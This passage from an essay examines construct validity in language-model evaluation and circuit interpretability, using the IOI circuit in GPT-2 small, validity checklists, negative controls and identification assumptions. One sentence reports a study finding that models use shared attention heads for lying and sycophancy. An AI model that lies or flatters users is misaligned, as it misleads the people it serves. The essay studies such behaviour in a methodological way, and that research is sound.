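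The correlations are hard to interpret because larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Suppose that reasoning and emotional intelligence scores each correlate 0.9 with size and have no other connection. They will then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so emotional intelligence would not appear independent of reasoning, as expected, even if the benchmarks were perfect. The expected link between reasoning and working memory could also appear only because both improve with size.

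Kearns therefore proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores with some measurement error. On results from a large public leaderboard, this statistical model fits better than ordinary factor models and predicts scores on new kinds of benchmark better than methods based on scaling laws. This suggests that a network for language models needs size as a variable, which no theory of human abilities would include.

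Lin is more sceptical about starting from human psychology. A questionnaire validated for people doesn't stay valid when the respondent is a language model, because changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. The same model may endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". In one experiment, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. Lin thinks the causal condition matters especially here, since good statistics can't establish what a score refers to, if anything. He wants researchers to develop computational analogues of psychological constructs that keep a construct's role in the theory but allow a different mechanism.

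Freiesleben agrees that the network for language models may end up looking different from the human one. He starts with the human theory because, he argues, people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, and will expect the other abilities that go with it. That is a good reason to test for those abilities, but a weaker reason to keep the word if the models fail the tests.

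Defining reasoning as a weighted average of task scores also conflicts with the causal account. An average can't cause the scores that go into it, so on that account a reasoning benchmark built this way would measure nothing, however well it fitted the network. Freiesleben can accept that, because he gave up the causal claim at the start. He also accepts that researchers with different networks have different concepts of reasoning. Two laboratories could then report different reasoning scores for the same model and both be right, which is close to what critics found unacceptable in Bridgman's view.

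## Applying construct validity to circuits

Most researchers use "the IOI circuit" to mean some mechanism in GPT-2 small for finding the indirect object, which a search can find or miss. On Bridgman's view, the term would mean whatever a particular search returns, so two searches that returned different heads would have defined two different things, and neither could be wrong.

On this second reading, a circuit can fully meet its specification and still be misnamed. The name "indirect object identification" implies two claims that each need their own evidence: that the model picks Mary because of her role in the sentence, and that it uses these heads to do so.

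### An anonymous checklist

Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 website, has an unusually detailed scheme for collecting this evidence, with 27 criteria across five types of validity. It adapts four of the types from social science and psychology and adds a fifth for the account researchers give of a circuit.

Mechanistic Validity doesn't list an author or an institution, and there doesn't seem to be a paper behind it, so it can be judged only on its arguments. It also reads like a draft. Its *Reading This Site* page refers to four validity types instead of five. According to its *The Five Validity Types* page, no published paper has reached the top grade, "validated", but its *Case Studies* page gives that grade to an account of how a toy network does modular addition. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* has stronger credentials because it appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference,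 but it tests only whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal.

The table condenses the grades for the 26 heads in Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of IOI.

| Validity type | Passes | Partial or complicated | Untested, unreported or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct: is the named thing a coherent concept? | Testable predictions; weights that fit the heads' roles | No redundant parts; agreement between independent methods | Specific to the task |
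| Internal: do these components do the computing? | Necessary; sufficient | Consistent results | Other tasks survive its removal; no artefacts from the ablation |
| External: does the claim hold more widely? | Large effect | Larger interventions have larger effects; robust to rewording | Can steer the model; no side effects; same in other models |
| Measurement: is the instrument trustworthy? | Beats random components | Same result on different prompts; covers the whole behaviour | Repeatable; sensitive to small changes in the circuit; calibrated |
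| Interpretive: does the evidence support the story? | Clear level of description; evidence suited to it; coherent story | Honest about scope | Excludes rival accounts |

The overall verdict is "causally suggestive", the second of five grades, which means there is good evidence that the heads contribute to the behaviour, but not that they are specifically responsible for it.

The grade should be lower under the framework's own rules. In Mechanistic Validity, *Measurement Theory* requires error bars for anything above the lowest grade, and *Philosophy of Science* requires researchers to state in advance what result would refute the claim. The case study finds neither for IOI, so the list of gaps is more useful than the grade.

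Some of the entries are also doubtful. The case study uses 87 percent both for what the circuit recovers on its own and for what the model loses without it, but these are measured by different experiments. If a network contained two copies of a circuit, one copy alone would recover 100 percent, but removing it would cause no loss. The case study also treats it as confirmed that both name orders use the same circuit, although Franco and colleagues and Rai and colleagues found substantial differences between them. It lists other models as untested, although Sun and Toneva have compared the GPT-2 and Pythia families on IOI.

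The most important evidence missing for the name "IOI circuit" is evidence of specificity. The case study's table lists three circuits to remove and four tasks to test after each removal. Only one of the twelve cells is filled in, the one showing how removing the IOI circuit affects IOI. To justify the name, researchers would also want evidence that removing the IOI circuit spares subject-verb agreement, and that removing the agreement circuit spares IOI. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation. Without it, the 26 heads could be a general mechanism for tracking who is who in a sentence.

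### When the method drives the result

The framework's most useful requirement is that independent methods find the same components. Mechanistic Validity's *Layers Overview* sorts methods into six families according to how they can go wrong. Patching runs the model and replaces some of its activity, while weight analysis examines the weights without running the model, so a flaw in one is unlikely to affect the other. Zero and mean ablation belong to the same family, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. ACDC's agreement with the manual IOI circuit is also weaker evidence, because both relied on replacing activity.

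Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* sets a minimum Jaccard index of 0.5 for two methods from different families. It gives IOI about 0.67, labelled a "project estimate", while the case study gives about 0.61 for the same figure, and neither number should count as a measurement. The 0.67 also appears in a hypothetical worked example in which two methods share 20 of 30 heads.

Even a real overlap of 0.67 would be hard to interpret alone, because two methods might agree just as well about circuits for different tasks. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix deals with this problem. Suppose that researchers use patching and weight analysis to find circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and that each circuit has 20 of the model's 144 heads:

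- 3 heads that appear in all four circuits
- 11 heads that the method returns for both tasks
- 3 heads that both methods return for this task
- 3 heads that appear in no other circuit

Repeating a search on new prompts changes only the last three heads. These are the resulting Jaccard indices, with the repeated searches on the diagonal:

| | IOI, patching | Greater-Than, patching | IOI, weights | Greater-Than, weights |
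|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, patching | 0.74 | | | |
| Greater-Than, patching | 0.54 | 0.74 | | |
| IOI, weights | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 | |
| Greater-Than, weights | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

If the task determined the result, the highest off-diagonal index would be for the same task with different methods. That index is only 0.18, while the same method on different tasks gives 0.54, so we can predict the heads better from the method than from the task. The 0.08 is about what two random sets of 20 heads would give. If we swapped the 11 and the 3 in the list, the 0.54 and 0.18 would also swap, and the circuits would pass.

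The patching search is repeatable and finds that two tasks share 14 of 20 heads, but 11 of those 14 show up only under patching. A researcher who used no other method would naturally conclude that the tasks share a mechanism. Patching may favour the 11 heads for no good reason, or the model may use them on most text and weight analysis may miss them. In either case, they aren't what makes this an IOI circuit.

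Two findings resemble parts of this pattern. The circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG consisted largely of the same MLPs whatever the task, which corresponds to the high same-method entries. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* reports the other half, an overlap of about zero between the components chosen by weight analysis and those chosen by a form of attribution patching. The site's construct validity page identifies the task as subject-verb agreement. This second finding is the project's own unpublished result, and the two findings come from separate experiments, so they don't form a single table.

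Other studies fill only the same-method entries. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that language models use shared attention heads for lying and for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. It ranks the heads on each task and compares the top-ranked ones. For a model with 144 heads, it would compare the top 12 from each task, which would share one head by chance on average. A larger overlap would rule out luck, but a ranking method that favours the same heads on every task would also produce one. Overlap with an unrelated third task would be a better baseline. The paper also tests whether the shared heads affect behaviour. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) applies one patching method to subject-verb agreement in several languages and compares the resulting maps of important heads. The similarities could well be real, but a second method would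 be needed to check that they don't come from the patching method itself.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 is also too simple. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, circuits from repeated searches with the same method overlapped by less than 0.5 on average, so the threshold would require more overlap between two methods than between repeated runs of one. Overlap is also a poor guide to what circuits do, so filling the table with the results of transfer tests would be more informative.

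### Controls that ought to fail

A circuit that is too broad will pass most of the usual tests. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, checks whether its results recover the components in published circuits, whether removing them destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. A set of general-purpose heads could pass all three checks. Removing it would destroy IOI along with much else, and it would easily beat a random circuit. Comparison with published circuits doesn't help much, because people found many of those by patching.

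*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, from the ICML conference in 2026, proposes negative controls, which are tests where a specific mechanism should have no effect. Its protocol makes four demands, and for IOI they might look like this:

| Demand | A possible test for the IOI heads |
|---|---|
| Survive irrelevant rewording | Move Mary and John from the store to the hospital |
| Fail on matched negatives | Use a similar sentence in which no name repeats, so the heads have nothing to detect |
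| Avoid damage elsewhere | Remove the heads and test subject-verb agreement |
| Beat cheap alternatives | Compare with the 26 heads that are most active on any text |

The paper also varies the strength of an intervention and plots its effect on the target behaviour against the damage to other behaviours. A circuit that gives a large effect with little damage is more specific than one that gives the same effect by breaking the model. In a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, evidence from the target behaviour alone could miss failures involving particular words and negation. Similarly, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tried three increasingly targeted kinds of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, and each apparent success failed a control for specificity.

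Mechanistic Validity's measure of specificity is the selectivity ratio. If F is a circuit's faithfulness, the ratio is

$$S = \frac{F(\text{own task}) - F(\text{other task})}{F(\text{own task})}$$

A value above 0.5 counts as strong. According to the site, no circuit paper reports this ratio, but it is easy to calculate from the results of Rai and colleagues. Their entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition, which gives 0.80. The two tasks are so different, though, that a high value is easy to reach.

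The circuit for IOI with ordinary names scored 0.73 on names and 0.56 when letters replaced them, a relative drop of only 0.23. A small drop is desirable here because people would expect a mechanism for finding indirect objects to work on "Person X" as well as on Mary. Whether a circuit should transfer depends on whether its label also covers the second task, so researchers have to decide what the label covers before they run the test. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* similarly argues that researchers can't conclude anything about a construct until they define it independently of the components the search found.

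### Stating what a claim assumes

Economists expect a paper about cause and effect to state its identification assumptions, the conditions under which its data would reveal the effect. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers about circuits should do the same. They list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components include every causal route to the behaviour, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel route, and the metric reflects the property of interest.

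A good score doesn't test these assumptions. Lin and Liu cite a study by Makelov and colleagues in which patching along the direction that seemed to carry a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, and so did activating another direction at right angles to it.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method, to see how often researchers state such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more partly did so. In a second audit of 30 papers, with two coders, Lin and Liu again found no such section. Either 19 or 26 of those papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements.

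The count of zero out of 30 is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they couldn't check whether a paper contained the section they were looking for. The ten-paper audit did search the main texts, but it had a single coder. In the larger audit, the two coders gave the same answer about disclosure for only 57 percent of papers, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field.

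They propose that every paper that makes causal claims should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. Test each main assumption, show how far the conclusions depend on it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

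Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for never considering parallel routes. This seems unfair, because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, which are such routes. In effect, they tested the second assumption and found it false. But under the rule, they would also have had to say that removing a name mover understates how much it normally contributes.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that rules like this can turn into boilerplate. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) favors guidelines that researchers keep revising on a shared platform, and warns against treating these guidelines as a definitive test of quality.

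In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to start by naming the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. For the 87 percent figure, the estimand is the share of the model's average logit difference that remains when everything outside the 26 heads is set to its average value on ABC prompts. A reader probably wants to know something else, such as how much of the preference for Mary depends on these heads when the model runs normally, and even an extremely precise estimate of the first quantity wouldn't answer that.

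Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for instance by calling a circuit found through patching "the" circuit. This result depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal claims. Joshi and colleagues accept that some of this wording may just be the field's habit of speech.

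A well-defined estimand can still be mislabeled. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that the emphasis on identifying causal effects has led researchers to neglect construct validity. A disclosure rule borrowed from economics could bring the same problem. In Lin and Liu's scheme, whether the label is correct depends mainly on the third assumption, that the metric reflects the property of interest. For IOI, this is the hardest of the three assumptions to test.

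### Looking inside

Circuit researchers can run GPT-2 small twice on the same prompt, with and without a particular head, and know that nothing else has changed. Psychologists lack this control because they cannot, for example, give a student the same exam twice and change only the student's anxiety. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about what would have happened on a particular input largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic when the claim specifies a head and a replacement value. Their view is more convincing for claims about a concept such as honesty, because nobody knows exactly which activity to replace.

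Researchers can also apply their methods to an untrained copy of the network, a control that psychologists don't have. Suppose an alignment test scores 0.48 on a trained model and 0.33 on the untrained copy. Training then accounts for only 0.15 of the score. The flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues tested would fail this check, since they scored 100 percent on models with random weights.

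Internal access can also settle questions that behaviour can't. *The price of knowing how a network computes* constructs two systems that compute the same function in different ways. They behave identically at a given response delay, but a single internal recording can distinguish them.

Some of the worries about psychological tests don't apply to circuits. For a test to be valid, Borsboom and colleagues require that the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. The 26 heads exist, and ablation shows that they affect the output. There is also independent evidence of what the name movers do, because their weights turn a name at the input into a higher logit for the same name.

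Even full access to a model's weights doesn't show how to describe a circuit's overall function. In the Docstring circuit, the heads might keep track of which variable belongs to which argument, or copy from a fixed position. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, the patching results fit both accounts, and nobody has tried prompts on which the two mechanisms would produce different outputs.

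IOI has the same problem, and a small change to the prompt would help. Compare these two:

| Prompt | Next word | Mary's role |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Receives the drink |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by | Mary | Gives the drink |

Mary is the right answer to both prompts and the only name that occurs once in each, but she isn't the indirect object in the second. If the 26 heads do equally well on both, they probably find the name that isn't repeated, whatever its role in the sentence, as the standard account of the circuit predicts. The heads would then be a mechanism for something broader than indirect object identification in one respect and narrower in another, since the same account fails when the sentence mentions Mary twice.

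### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers think that naming a circuit correctly matters less than what people can do with it. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic approach that Nanda and colleagues argued for in 2025. Under this approach, researchers choose a measurable proxy task where success would help with some ultimate goal, and judge their methods by results on that task instead of by internal scores.

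An advantage of this approach is that it gives no credit to a well-validated mechanism that nobody can use. It also fits cases where a tool works but the explanation of why it works is doubtful. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. The edits have strong effects, but the evidence that the model stores those facts in the edited layers is weak.

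Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it carries over to the goal. Many internal explanations may fit success on the proxy, and some of them would imply failure on the goal. For example, researchers have trained detectors on features from sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a combination of learned features. These detectors can do well on familiar data but fail when the inputs change.

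A pragmatist can answer that this, too, can be tested by trying the detector on new inputs, without a theory of the mechanism. That works well when the inputs that matter are available, but not for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to try out, which are where people would most like to have an explanation to rely on.

Like "performs the task", "useful" is incomplete until someone states the target. Removing head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, would probably help someone who wants GPT-2 small to favour the right name on IOI prompts, but it could hinder someone who wants the model to stop repeating words.
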